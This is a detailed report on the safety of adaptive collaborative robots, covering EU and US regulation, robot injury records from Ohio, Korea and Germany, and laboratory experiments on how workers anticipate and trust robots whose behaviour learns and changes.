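Until 27 July 2026, a manufacturer whose robot used AI for a safety function faced two sets of rules, the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act of 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex, so the Act's technical requirements no longer apply directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine.

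The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect AI Act rules, including those on risk management, data quality, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Monitoring after sale could matter most for a learning robot, because the initial assessment describes only its first version.

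The German occupational safety body KAN writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need two separate conformity assessments, but that the real effect depends on what the delegated acts contain.

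Between January 2027 and August 2028, the Machinery Regulation may apply without the detailed AI requirements. Its rules on foreseeable evolution, control systems and notified bodies will still cover AI during that time. Manufacturers can also follow harmonised standards written for the AI Act, once the Commission has published references to them. Authorities will then presume that high-risk AI that follows these standards meets the corresponding requirements of the Machinery Regulation.

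### A learning planner outside the safety function

The planner that chooses handovers at the gearbox bench falls under different rules from a network that decides when the arm must stop. Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety function is one that carries out a protective measure, so choosing the next part is not a safety function as long as independent functions limit the arm's force or keep it away from people.

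| Software at the gearbox bench | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|
| Person detector without machine learning, sold separately | Manufacturer, if it fully applies suitable harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Person detector that keeps learning | Notified body |
| Person detector trained in advance and then frozen | Unclear |
| Learning planner with independent safety functions | Integrator, as part of the whole installation |

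The planner does not need assessment by a notified body, but the rest of the law still applies to it. The rules on foreseeable evolution and on staying within the defined task and movement space apply to machinery with self-evolving behaviour in general, so the integrator must assess what the planner could learn. The law is more permissive here than ISO/IEC's technical report on AI and functional safety, whose table allows such a planner to learn only offline.

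Under the AI Act, the answer depends on the meaning of "safety component". The Omnibus narrowed the term by specifying that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks. The Omnibus preamble excludes AI meant solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or performance optimisation, which describes a planner intended only to save time. But the definition still includes any component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons". A planner without independent protection could meet that condition whatever its supplier intended.

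The emphasis on intended purpose also gives suppliers a reason to word their labels carefully. A supplier could market a motion predictor as a productivity tool while the integrator uses its output to shorten the protective separation distance. The predictor would then be part of a protective measure, and the integrator would have to treat it as such under the Machinery Regulation, regardless of the supplier's label.

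The AI Act may also apply to a planner through its list of high-risk uses in employment. As adopted in 2024, the list includes systems that allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour or personal traits, and systems that monitor workers' performance. A planner that gives the slower worker fewer bearings to press could fit that description, while one that only decides which part to fetch probably doesn't. The shift to the Machinery Regulation affects only AI that is high-risk because of its role in a product, so a planner on the employment list would still have to meet the AI Act's own requirements from 2 December 2027.

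### The American approach

The United States has no equivalent of the CE mark for industrial robots, and no law requires an independent body to approve a machine-learned safety function before sale. The main robot standard is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of ISO 10218:2025. It is voluntary, although a customer can make it binding by writing it into a purchase contract. An integrator who follows it does much the same risk assessment as one in Europe.

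In the United States, legal pressure falls mainly on the employer. OSHA has no specific standard for robots, so it relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding and on isolating energy during maintenance, and on the general duty clause of the 1970 Occupational Safety and Health Act. That clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To enforce it, OSHA has to show that the hazard existed, that the employer or the industry recognised it, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. A voluntary standard such as R15.06 can serve as evidence of both recognition and feasibility, so ignoring it carries a legal risk.

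The general duty clause avoids one difficulty in European law because it applies regardless of who modified the robot, or whether anyone did. If the robot has learned to lower housings where workers rest their hands, and the employer knows about it, the employer has to act.

A duty that covers only "recognised" hazards may not cover what a robot learns. A crushing hazard under a robot arm is well known, but an employer could argue that nobody had recognised the danger in a particular learned sequence until it injured someone. Under European law, the manufacturer must look for such sequences before the robot enters service. An employer in the United States who wants the same protection can require that assessment in the purchase contract, along with a list of what the robot is allowed to learn.

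## What injury records show about people and robots

Accident records in the United States, South Korea and Germany are fairly consistent about how conventional robots hurt people, but they contain very little about cobots. If a robot injures someone while performing a sequence of movements it learned, the official record may not show that the sequence was learned.

### A thousand claims in Ohio

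*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest set of robot injury claims assembled so far. Most of the researchers work at NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety. The claims came from Ohio's state insurer, which covers about two thirds of the state's workers.

The team searched the claims for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "teach pendant" (a handheld robot controller) and found 2,399 candidates. Three reviewers read the one-to-three-sentence description of the incident in every candidate claim and rated on a five-point scale how likely it was that a robot was involved. They kept 1,076 claims.

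| Cause | Claims | Share of claims | Share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with objects or equipment | 623 | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Overexertion and bodily reaction | 222 | 20.6% | 27.1% |
| Falls, slips and trips | 114 | 10.6% | 29.5% |
| Harmful substances or environments | 93 | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| Other or unknown | 24 | 2.2% | 1.3% |

Robot-related claims cover more than people being hit by robots. The contact group includes 301 people who were struck by something, 165 who bumped into something and 144 who were caught or squeezed. The overexertion group includes people who strained their backs lifting robot parts or repeatedly loading a robot.

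Most of the injuries were minor. In 85 percent of claims the worker missed seven days or fewer, and half of all claims cost $532 or less. All the claims together cost $8.3 million, and about half of that went to six people who could never work again. Five falls in construction accounted for another 15 percent. The total cost therefore depends heavily on a few severe cases and is a poor guide to how often robots hurt people.

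Yearly claims ranged from 29 to 90 and fell by 51 percent over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that safety standards may have helped, including those for collaborative applications from 2012 and 2016. That is plausible, especially as the number of robots was growing. But the researchers lacked reliable employee counts for some employers, so they could only count claims, and Ohio's factories employed far fewer people in 2020 than in 2001. The drop in manufacturing claims from 68 to 23 is based only on 2001 and 2020, when the pandemic closed many plants for weeks. The researchers also didn't compare the decline with the trend for other injuries, so robot standards may have contributed little.

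Claims in the service sector rose from 6 to 8 a year, which is too small a change to mean much. Of the sector's 158 claims, 114 came from temporary employment agencies, and 98 of those workers were in manufacturing jobs. A temporary worker at an adaptive bench, like the right-handed worker who takes over from a left-handed one, could be working beside a robot that has adapted to somebody else.

### Why 75.7 percent is not an injury rate for cobots

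According to the study's abstract, 75.7 percent of the claims involved robotic arms for collaborative applications in a shared workspace. The data can't support the conclusion that cobots cause three quarters of robot injuries, although the figure suggests this when quoted alone.

Two reviewers classified the robot in each claim from the same short descriptions, and a third examined their disagreements. They coded 815 claims as collaborative, 34 as autonomous or automatic, and 227 as undetermined. The collaborative category covered applications "such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection, and welding". Fenced robots have done all these jobs for decades. ISO's definition depends on a shared task or workspace, not on the type of job.

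The study's other counts show that its collaborative category is loose. Of the 1,076 claims, reviewers found that the robot was uncaged in only 336 and caged in 150, and they couldn't tell in the other 590 (54.8 percent). Even if all 336 uncaged robots were in the collaborative group, the robot was caged or its cage status was unknown in at least 479 of the 815 collaborative claims. Reviewers could confirm that the robot had power in only 522 claims, so they couldn't confirm it in at least 293 of the collaborative claims.

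The dates also cast doubt on the 75.7 percent figure. ISO published its first full framework for collaborative robots in 2011, halfway through the study period. Since yearly claims were falling, more than half of the 1,076 injuries probably happened before then. Even in 2015, cobots made up only about 3 percent of installed robots. The figure is most likely so high because reviewers chose "collaborative" whenever a description mentioned someone working with a robot, as most descriptions of robot injuries would.

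An injury rate requires the number of hours people spent near each type of robot, so even perfect coding would not have produced one. Suppose a company's cobot benches produce ten claims a year and its fenced cells produce two. If people work a million hours at the benches and 100,000 in the cells, the benches have one claim per 100,000 hours and the cells have two, even though the benches account for 83 percent of the claims. The Ohio study has no data on hours spent near robots, and Suresh and colleagues state that they could not calculate rates.

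### Severe injuries and deaths

A second American source, *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024), found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that employers sent to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet.

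Pinching or pinning was among the most frequent ways stationary robots injured people, according to *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, which draws on OSHA injury data. Sanders and colleagues call for collision avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet, which would rule out a body model that ends at the wrists.

Employers have to file these reports only for an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. The database covers 32 of 54 states and territories, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, which also uses it. The other 22 run their own safety programmes. One is Michigan, a centre of the car industry with a great many robots, so its accidents are not among the 77.

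The main source on deaths is Layne (2023), *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*. Layne, also at NIOSH, searched a national census of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths involving robots, about 1.6 a year. In 32 of them, the robot hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power. Most seem to have involved traditional industrial robots.

The census had no separate injury code for robots, so Layne also relied on keywords and probably missed some deaths. Comparing the two NIOSH studies suggests that some deaths are missing from compensation claims too. Layne found six robot deaths in Ohio between 1992 and 2017, but the Ohio study contains only one claim for death benefits between 2001 and 2020. The periods differ, but very large employers, which use many robots, tend to insure themselves, so their accidents don't appear in the state insurer's data.

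### When the accidents happen

National figures from South Korea and Germany come from government agencies and accident insurers rather than robot vendors. Lee and colleagues studied 369 accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019 and found that 52 percent of the victims were caught or crushed and 36 percent were in collisions. Hands and fingers were injured most often, at 31 percent, followed by the head or face at 24 percent. Injuries to the face are a particular concern with force-limited robots because the face has the lowest contact limit.

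In the thesis *The risk analysis for the introduction of collaborative robots*, Kim (2020) examined mostly the same Korean accidents, including 28 that Kim calls fatalities. The legal definition of that term also covers accidents that seriously injure two people or harm more than ten, so some of the 28 may not have killed anyone. A fence surrounded the robot in 24 of the 28 accidents. In 13 of those 24, the switch meant to stop the robot when someone opens the gate was also properly installed.

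Injuries caused by robots in Korea led to an average of 671 lost working days, compared with 280 for all manufacturing injuries. People with more than 20 years in the job made up 9 percent of those injured by robots but 3 percent of those injured in manufacturing as a whole. Experience may protect workers less from robots than from other hazards, or the difference may reflect the long careers common in the car industry, where many of the robots are.

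BGHM, the German insurer for wood and metal firms, analysed 52 severe accidents at robot installations, and Umbreit (2019) breaks them down by activity in *Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration*. Records from different countries seem to differ on when accidents happen.

| Records | Cases | Maintenance, repair or cleaning | Operation or production |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths (Layne) | 41 | 59% | – |
| Korean accidents (Lee and colleagues) | 369 | 43% | 46% |
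| Serious Korean accidents (Kim) | 28 | 71% | 29% |
| Severe German accidents (Umbreit) | 52 | 10% | 77%, including faults |

Much of the disagreement is about how to classify fault clearing. Layne treats it as maintenance. Of the 17 deaths whose descriptions specified the maintenance task, 12 involved a person freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The Korean figure for operation includes people who removed a stray object without properly stopping the robot. The German figure combines production and faults. In the later slides *Industrierobotik*, Umbreit (2021) attributes more than three quarters of robot accidents to fault clearing alone, citing national data for 2010 to 2018. That is so close to the earlier 77 percent that the word "production" may have been left out of the category name.

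By either German figure, injuries commonly happen when a person reaches in to fix something while the robot can still move. At a fenced cell, opening the gate marks the change from working with the robot to working on it, and should stop the robot. The gearbox bench has no gate to mark that change, and picking a jammed screw out of the gripper takes much the same movement as taking a part from it.

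### Waiting or stopped

NIOSH and its state partners investigate some deaths individually, and Layne summarises several. In one, a laser-guided forklift reactivated and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. In another, an injection moulding machine began its next cycle automatically while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. A third worker died when a light sensor was accidentally tripped and set a robotic platform in motion. No one had properly shut off and locked out the machine's power in any of these cases.

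The Shizuoka Labour Bureau (2026) reports a more recent death in Japan. In June 2025, an agency worker was operating equipment on a welding line and, to check its condition, leaned in between a transfer robot and the fixture that holds parts for welding. The robot trapped the worker against the fixture, and the worker died in January 2026 without regaining consciousness.

These accounts don't record what the victims expected. But the forklift and the moulding machine were ready to restart, and their victims may have mistaken a waiting machine for a stopped one. If so, these deaths resulted from mismatched expectations and involved no artificial intelligence.

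Adaptive behaviour could make this mistake easier to make. A robot with a fixed program always waits at the same points in its cycle, and workers can learn where those are. A robot that infers goals also waits when it cannot determine which part the worker wants. If the worker reaches toward the left tray during such a pause to pick up a dropped screw, the robot may interpret the reach as a sign that the worker wants a bearing and start moving its arm.

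### No documented accident with an adaptive robot

None of the injuries in these records is identified as caused by a robot that was limiting its contact force or acting on an inferred goal. Published investigations of such accidents, if there are any, are hard to find. *Cobots*, a chapter in a German trade handbook, reports that accidents with cobots have happened and have rarely been fatal, but it gives too little detail to establish what went wrong.

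Official accident lists rarely identify the kind of robot involved. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the word "robot" include a February 2024 case in which a robot arm crushed a worker to death, but the entry's title doesn't specify the kind of arm or its operating mode. The results also include a worker's death from natural causes.

Kim, who worked for Korea's occupational safety agency, also found no direct evidence on cobot accidents and built a statistical model instead. It predicted that cobots would cause accidents at about the average rate for Korean manufacturing. This is an informed guess, because the model used data on ordinary robots, supplemented by assumptions from the literature and Kim's own experience. It also left out force-limited robots, so the prediction covers only robots that keep a distance from workers.

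The lack of documented accidents is weak evidence of safety, partly because people may spend little time close to cobots. Most cobots do simple jobs, often without any human interaction, according to *Kollaborative Industrieroboter* (2023), a briefing by the Austrian Academy of Sciences for the country's parliament. A cobot that loads a machine by itself all day adds to the number of cobots in use but provides little evidence about the risk when a cobot hands parts to a person.

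Many injuries would also be too minor to record. A worker bruised by a force-limited robot may never see a doctor, and OSHA's severe injury reports would leave the case out anyway. Suresh and colleagues add that some workers don't file claims because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system.

Other injuries might be recorded without any mention of a robot, so a keyword search would miss them. If a worker flinches from the arm and hits an elbow on a fixture, the claim may list only a struck elbow. If the robot learns to hand over parts at the far end of the bench, the resulting back strain may look like ordinary overexertion.

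A year without recorded injuries is weaker evidence of safety when the records are incomplete. Suppose 1,000 adaptive robots each spend 1,000 hours a year beside people, and the year's records show no injuries caused by them. If the records captured every such injury, the true rate would, with 95 percent confidence, be below about three per million hours. If only one injury in 20 were both reported and identifiable as caused by an adaptive robot, that limit would rise to about 60 per million hours, or 60 injuries a year among these robots.

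### What a useful accident record would contain

Suresh and colleagues want injury reports to include the robot's model number, and Sanders and colleagues want more structured and detailed descriptions. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering a separate injury code for robots when Layne's study appeared. These changes would make robot accidents easier to find and count. But a model number identifies only the type of arm, and the same model may hand over seals at one plant and swing a blade behind a fence at another. It also can't show whether the robot did what the worker expected.

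A claim from the gearbox bench might read, "Employee reached for part and robot arm struck hand." The claim doesn't show why. If the scanner failed to detect the worker, it needs repair. If the robot wrongly inferred that the worker wanted a bearing, it needs a better model or a slower approach. If it guessed correctly but moved earlier than it had the day before, because it had learned to save time, the remedy is to limit its learning or warn the worker. Telling these causes apart would take at least four pieces of information.

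| Information | Source | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Operating mode and active safety functions | Safety controller's log | Whether the arm was running, waiting, stopped or under hand guidance |
| The robot's inferred goal, its confidence and its planned movement | Planner's log for the seconds before the accident | Whether it acted on a wrong guess |
| What the worker was doing and expected the robot to do | Early interview | Whether the movement came as a surprise |
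| Recent software changes, including learned ones | Update history and saved copies of the model | Whether the robot's behaviour had changed |

The planner's log is the easiest to lose. A robot may update its estimate of the worker's intent 30 times a second and keep none of the old values, so it would have to save the last half minute whenever a protective stop or a collision occurred. If the robot learns online, it would also have to save the model itself, because retraining after every cycle could overwrite the version that caused the accident before anyone investigated. The logs that European law will require don't cover an ordinary planner's choices.

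The worker's expectation is harder to record because no device stores it. Laboratory researchers can observe surprise as it happens, but an accident investigator has to ask the worker afterwards. The worker should answer before seeing the robot's log, since people who know how an event turned out tend to remember having expected it. A worker who fears blame may also answer less candidly.

Existing accident categories encourage that fear. Umbreit (2017), an earlier German analysis of 51 severe accidents, attributes 39 percent to misconduct, such as climbing over a barrier, and another 22 percent to tampering with safeguards. Kim estimated the share due to human error from the 13 Korean accidents in which both the fence and the gate switch were working. But working safeguards don't establish that the worker was at fault. The worker may have had good reason to think the robot had stopped, and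 an investigator who records "human error" has no reason to check whether that was the case.

Investigators would also need the same data from ordinary work for comparison. Suppose the robot had guessed the worker's goal wrong just before 6 of 20 injuries, or 30 percent. If it also guesses wrong in 30 percent of harmless encounters, its wrong guesses don't help explain the injuries. If it guesses wrong in only 3 percent of harmless encounters, wrong guesses are ten times as common before injuries, and the designers should investigate them first.

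## Experiments on workers' expectations of adaptive robots

Unlike accident investigators, laboratory researchers can change a robot's behaviour on purpose and measure how people respond.

In an early experiment, published in 2015, Przemyslaw Lasota and Julie Shah compared a robot that planned its path around the person's next task with one that did not adapt. The adaptive robot reduced idle time and left people more satisfied. However, comfort varies a lot from person to person. According to *A Review on Human Comfort Factors, Measurements, and Improvements in Human–Robot Collaboration*, some prefer a robot to work close to them and others want it farther away.

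A separate pilot, described in *Developing an Adaptive Robotic Assistant for Close Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration in Space*, suggests how large such effects can be. Teams whose robot planned its paths to reduce risk finished the task 13 percent faster, with 24 percent more simultaneous movement by person and robot and a 19.9 percent larger average distance between them. This is encouraging because protective methods usually trade speed against distance. But contact depends on the closest approach, so a robot that keeps well away for most of a cycle and then passes very close to the worker's hand can still have a large average distance.

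### Swapping jobs to learn a shared plan

Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, tested whether a person and a robot could learn to expect the same things of each other. They recruited 36 people from MIT for a simple industrial task. The person places screws in three positions, and the robot drills them. Some people like to place all the screws first, while others want each one drilled before they place the next. The researchers asked for each participant's preference and then deliberately started the robot with a different plan.

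All participants trained with a virtual robot. One group used cross-training, a method from human teams in which partners swap jobs. The participant placed screws while the robot drilled, then drilled while the robot placed screws. The robot learned what the person tended to do from the first kind of round, and what the person wanted a driller to do from the second. The comparison group always placed screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. Everyone then did the task with a real industrial robot, which followed the plan learned in training.

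| Measure | Swapped jobs | Rated the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's drilling actions that matched the participant's wishes | 96% | 75% |
| Agreement with "I trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time" (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| Time both moved at once | 5.4 s | 3.2 s |
| Time the person waited | 7.2 s | 10.2 s |
| Time the robot waited | 4.6 s | 9.2 s |

The three times come from only 20 participants, who all wanted to place the next screw while the robot drilled the previous one. The paper reports a 41 percent cut in the time people waited, but its averages show a 29 percent cut. The 41 percent is how much longer the comparison group waited.

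It is unclear how much of the benefit came from people understanding the robot better, because someone who takes over the drilling also shows the robot exactly what to do, which is much more informative than a rating. Nikolaidis and Shah found that some participants in the comparison group waited because they didn't know what the robot would do next, and others because the robot had learned the wrong plan.

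### Movements that give away the goal

A worker who has never trained with a robot can still try to read its movements. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), compared three ways of planning a reach:

- Functional motion gets to the goal without collisions, but may twist and turn on the way.
- Predictable motion takes the efficient path that someone who already knew the goal would expect.
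- Legible motion helps someone who doesn't know the goal to work it out early, usually by exaggerating the arm's direction.

The legible planner looks for the path with the highest score on

∫ P(goal | movement so far) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

where P is the probability that an observer would assign to the true goal, and f gives more weight to the start of the movement. Suppose a direct reach to the right tray would lead an observer to assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 at three successive moments, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. The score is 0.6. If the arm first swings out to the right, and the probabilities become 0.7, 0.9 and 1, the score rises to about 0.82.

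Eighteen people from the local community, five of them with a technical background, prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Participants recognised the goal 33 percent sooner with legible than with predictable motion when the cups stood close together, but the type of motion made no difference when the cups were far apart.

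The time saved did not clearly shorten the whole task. Some participants guessed the cup early but then looked back at the robot to make sure, and the difference in total time was not statistically significant. Functional motion was much worse than either alternative, but the researchers had picked the least readable of a small set of functional paths, which exaggerated its faults.

With functional motion, some people leaned back or moved their hands in a curve around the arm, and many looked surprised when the arm started moving. Most were still willing to work while it moved. Dragan and colleagues suspect that people trust a robot too much in a laboratory. One participant noticed that the cups always came in the same order and was among the fastest even with functional motion. At a bench with a fixed routine, workers may rely far more on the order of parts than on the shape of the robot's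 movement, and they lose that cue when the robot learns a new order.

In the questionnaires, participants also rated legible motion as the one they would have expected, although it is less direct than predictable motion. In an online follow-up with 16 people who had no task to coordinate, about 70 percent chose the predictable motion instead. It seems that people who find a movement easy to work with come to believe they expected it, so interviews may not reliably show what workers expected.

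Readable motion also gives the integrator more possible contact to assess, because an arm that swings wide to show its goal passes through places that a direct path would avoid. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, had already found that legibility and predictability can conflict.

### When the robot signals one thing and does another

An adaptive robot may signal where it is going and then go somewhere else. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026), in *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, tested a similar situation at the Technical University of Berlin. A Sawyer cobot reached for one of six coloured squares, and participants had to select the right square on a tablet as quickly as possible. A screen on the robot showed eyes looking at the target, an arrow pointing to it, or nothing. The cue appeared one second before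 the arm moved.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with 42 people, 14 for each kind of cue. Most were students. Each participant saw 38 movements, and in two of them the eyes or arrow indicated the wrong square.

While the cues were reliable, eyes helped people identify the target sooner. Averaged over each experiment, people shown eyes took 3.7 and 3.6 seconds, compared with 4.4 and 4.1 seconds for people shown no cue. After the two wrong cues, people shown eyes or arrows slowed down, and eyes no longer had a significant advantage over no cue. The advantage largely returned over the next dozen correct movements.

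Trust followed a similar course. These are the averages from the first experiment, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Cue | Before the errors | After the block with two errors | After 12 more correct movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 3.75 | 2.36 | 3.39 |
| Arrows | 4.14 | 3.18 | 3.93 |
| None | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.96 |

The drop was nearly the same in the second experiment, from 3.82 to 2.54 with eyes and from 3.96 to 3.14 with arrows. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch found no significant difference between trust before the errors and trust at the end of the first experiment. But with 14 people in a group, a lasting loss of a third of a point would be easy to miss.

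Nine of the 56 people who received cues did not report the mismatch when asked about faulty behaviour. They sat behind two tables with their heads on a chin rest, so they were in no danger. A worker at a bench who overlooks a wrong signal may put a hand where the robot's arm is about to go.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers did not tell participants what the cues meant. Many participants ignored the cues, which did not speed up predictions and had no systematic effect on workload. A signal light added to a bench without explanation might have just as little effect.

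### The same mistake again, or a new one

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) studied repeated robot failures. Fifty-four people each solved six puzzles with a robot that placed four of each puzzle's seven pieces. In every second puzzle, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece but moved as if holding it. Some participants saw the same failure three times, and others saw each kind once.

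Trust and perceived intelligence fell less when a robot repeated the same failure than when it made a series of different ones. This fits other research that Tabatabaei and colleagues describe, in which logistics professionals came to trust an imperfect AI planning system more as they learned to anticipate its suggestions. People seem to tolerate a fault better if they know when to expect it. A robot that keeps learning may replace a familiar mistake with a rarer one that the worker does not expect.

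Participants also rated robots higher when they acknowledged a failure. A fully aware robot drew its arm back, explained what had gone wrong and corrected the mistake if it had misplaced or dropped a piece. A partly aware robot only said that something might be wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary. Both were rated higher than a robot that carried on regardless, so acknowledging the problem probably helps even if the robot doesn't fix it.

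### Proxies for injury

All of these experiments measured things that might be related to injury, rather than injuries themselves. The researchers rightly chose tasks in which a failure could not hurt anyone.

| Outcome | Possible connection with injury |
|---|---|
| Distance from the robot | More room to stop, but people may also keep away because they are afraid |
| Surprise or startle | A worker may recoil into a fixture or toward the arm |
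| Time to recognise the robot's goal | A worker who recognises it late has less time to move away |
| Trust | Too little makes people hesitate, and too much may make them careless |
| Idle time and workload | Mostly efficiency and strain, with an indirect link through haste or fatigue |

A larger distance between person and robot can be interpreted as a good or a bad sign. In the pilot, it counted as a safety improvement because the robot's planner had created it. In the cross-training experiment, some people in the comparison group stood back while the robot moved, which Nikolaidis and Shah interpreted as a possible sign of tension. However, the two groups did not differ significantly when asked how comfortable they felt near the robot.

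Trust is also a poor measure of coordination. Before the errors in the first Berlin experiment, people shown eyes on the screen trusted the robot exactly as much as people shown no cues, although they predicted its movements faster. Startle is probably more closely related to physical harm because it involves a sudden movement, but Kirschner and colleagues' startle ratings also included raised eyebrows.

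The experiments would have been far too small to establish a low injury rate even if researchers had let people work within reach of the arm and counted injuries. The two Berlin experiments together had 3,192 movements. If all of them had been handovers and nobody had been hurt, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the injury rate would still be about one in 1,060 handovers. The gearbox bench has five handovers every 100 seconds, so it would reach 1,060 in about six hours.

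The participants are a further limitation. *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* tested the kind of motion an adaptive robot might produce, but its 48 participants were students and employees of a university. A session in Berlin contained about as many movements as 13 minutes at the gearbox bench. Someone who has taken a bearing from the same place thousands of times has probably stopped watching the arm, so a change might surprise them more than it would a newcomer.

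Research with people who work near robots every day is less controlled but more relevant. *But where are you going* combines five studies at a large warehouse that uses mobile robots. Workers cared most about how the robots moved, including whether they moved consistently, kept their distance, gave people priority and showed that they had sensed someone. Of these, consistent movement is the hardest to achieve in a robot that learns.

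### Two models that chase each other

A robot and a worker each build a model of the other from past behavior, so when one adapts, the other's model goes out of date.

People can change while they work with a robot, but research on prediction often leaves this out. *A Study on the Effects of Cognitive Overloading and Distractions*, which concerns robots that help people dress, notes that earlier work treats the person's collaborative state as constant. In the cross-training experiment, 8 of the 36 participants changed their preferred way of working during training. Among those who swapped jobs, the robot remained significantly less certain about the people who had changed.

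Suppose the robot at the gearbox bench has delivered bearings on the left for weeks. Today the worker's left hand is holding a seal in place, so the worker reaches to the right while the robot's arm moves to the left as usual. Assume the worker and the robot each need half a second to detect where the other is heading and change direction.

| Time | Worker's hand | Robot's arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Heads right, because the left hand is busy | Heads left, as it has learned |
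| 0.5 s | Turns left to meet the arm | Turns right to meet the hand |
| 1.0 s | Turns right to meet the arm | Turns left to meet the hand |
| 1.5 s | Turns left again | Turns right again |

The same thing happens when two people meet in a corridor and both step to the same side. Each correctly recognised where the other was heading, but that information was half a second old by the time they acted on it. If only one had adapted, they would have met after the first turn.

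The reversals also bring the worker's hand and the robot's arm toward each other in the space between the two places. If the hand moves at 1 metre per second and the arm at 0.58, their relative speed is 1.58 metres per second. The contact formula then gives a force of about 327 newtons on a free hand, above the limit of 280. An independent safety function should slow the arm before it hits the hand that hard, but the mismatch would make it act more often.

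The same exchange can happen over days. If the robot retrains overnight on the worker's reaches to the right, while the worker decides to go back to the left because the robot kept predicting it, they will be mismatched again in the morning. When learning is slow, each may fail to detect that the other is also adapting.

*Becoming Team Members* studied people and a robot learning together over eight runs. Participants' ratings of how fluently they and the robot worked together fell after the first run, recovered, then fell in the sixth and recovered again. Repeated mutual adjustment may explain this pattern, but the task also allowed very different strategies and could become unsolvable, which would lower the ratings too.

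### Breaking the loop

The simplest way to resolve the example is for one side to commit. If the robot held its course to the left for another half second, the worker's hand would arrive there too. In *Visual Proactivity*, Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026) built a mobile robot that tries to persuade a person to change destination. Thirty people aged 20 to 64 carried an object to one of four handover points. The robot predicted where each person was going, 2.5 seconds ahead. If another point was closer to the robot, the robot moved partly toward that point to suggest a change. In the paper's example, a person heading for point 4 notices this and switches to point 3.

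Bo and colleagues conclude that such signals improve coordination. The robot never exceeded 0.35 metres per second, and the study covers only the approach, not the handover itself. There is also a tension with the tea experiment, because the robot steers toward a weighted average of the two points, and an arm that heads between two places is harder to read than one that exaggerates its direction. And when a suggestion succeeds, the person no longer goes where the robot predicted.

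A separate signal can show where the arm will go without changing its path. At the gearbox bench, a light could mark the next handover place before the arm moves. The Berlin results suggest that this could save a worker around half a second, provided the worker knows what the light means and the robot does what it has signalled. Once the light is on, the arm should therefore go to that place or stop, even if the robot's estimate changes. The arm will sometimes make a useless trip, but that seems acceptable if it means workers can rely on the signal.

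Grushko, Vysocký and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a haptic device to communicate the robot's planned path to workers through touch rather than sight. They argue that people become anxious when a robot changes course and comes closer without warning. But every extra message takes attention away from the work. *TanCRAFT* (2026), which warns people about assembly errors before they make them, is designed to address this problem, and its developers argue for intervening selectively.

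Limiting how fast the robot's behaviour changes is a plausible remedy, but the evidence for it is indirect. People coped better with a familiar failure than with varied ones, and the warehouse workers wanted consistency, but none of these experiments varied the pace of learning. Slower change is not necessarily better, because if a handover place drifts by 1 cm a day, the worker may never notice and still end up twisting 60 cm farther after two months. A single announced change between shifts would be easier for the worker to learn and for an integrator to assess.

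The robot can also let the worker decide. When the robot built by Bo and colleagues could not tell the person's goal from movement alone, it slowed down and asked the person to choose. The gearbox bench has 180 handovers an hour, too many for the robot to ask every time. Asking only in the most doubtful 5 percent would mean nine questions an hour.

However, people may not want to be asked about corrections. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which robots that fixed their own mistakes without permission restored trust better than robots that waited for approval. That is fine for a puzzle piece, but at the gearbox bench an unrequested correction is another unexpected arm movement, possibly just as the worker reaches in to fix the same mistake. The fully aware robot in the puzzle experiment drew its arm back and explained the failure. It would be sensible for the gearbox robot to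 do the same, then make the correction once the worker's hands are clear.

Training has produced some of the strongest results, but workers may begin it with low expectations. Before the connector-assembly trials, Huang and colleagues surveyed their 10 participants, who generally trusted a robot with simple tasks but had significantly less confidence that it could recognise their intentions. Cross-training might raise that confidence, since workers practise the robot's role as well as their own. The benefit should last longest if the robot stops learning after training, as it did in the drilling experiment, because otherwise workers will have trained with an earlier version of it.

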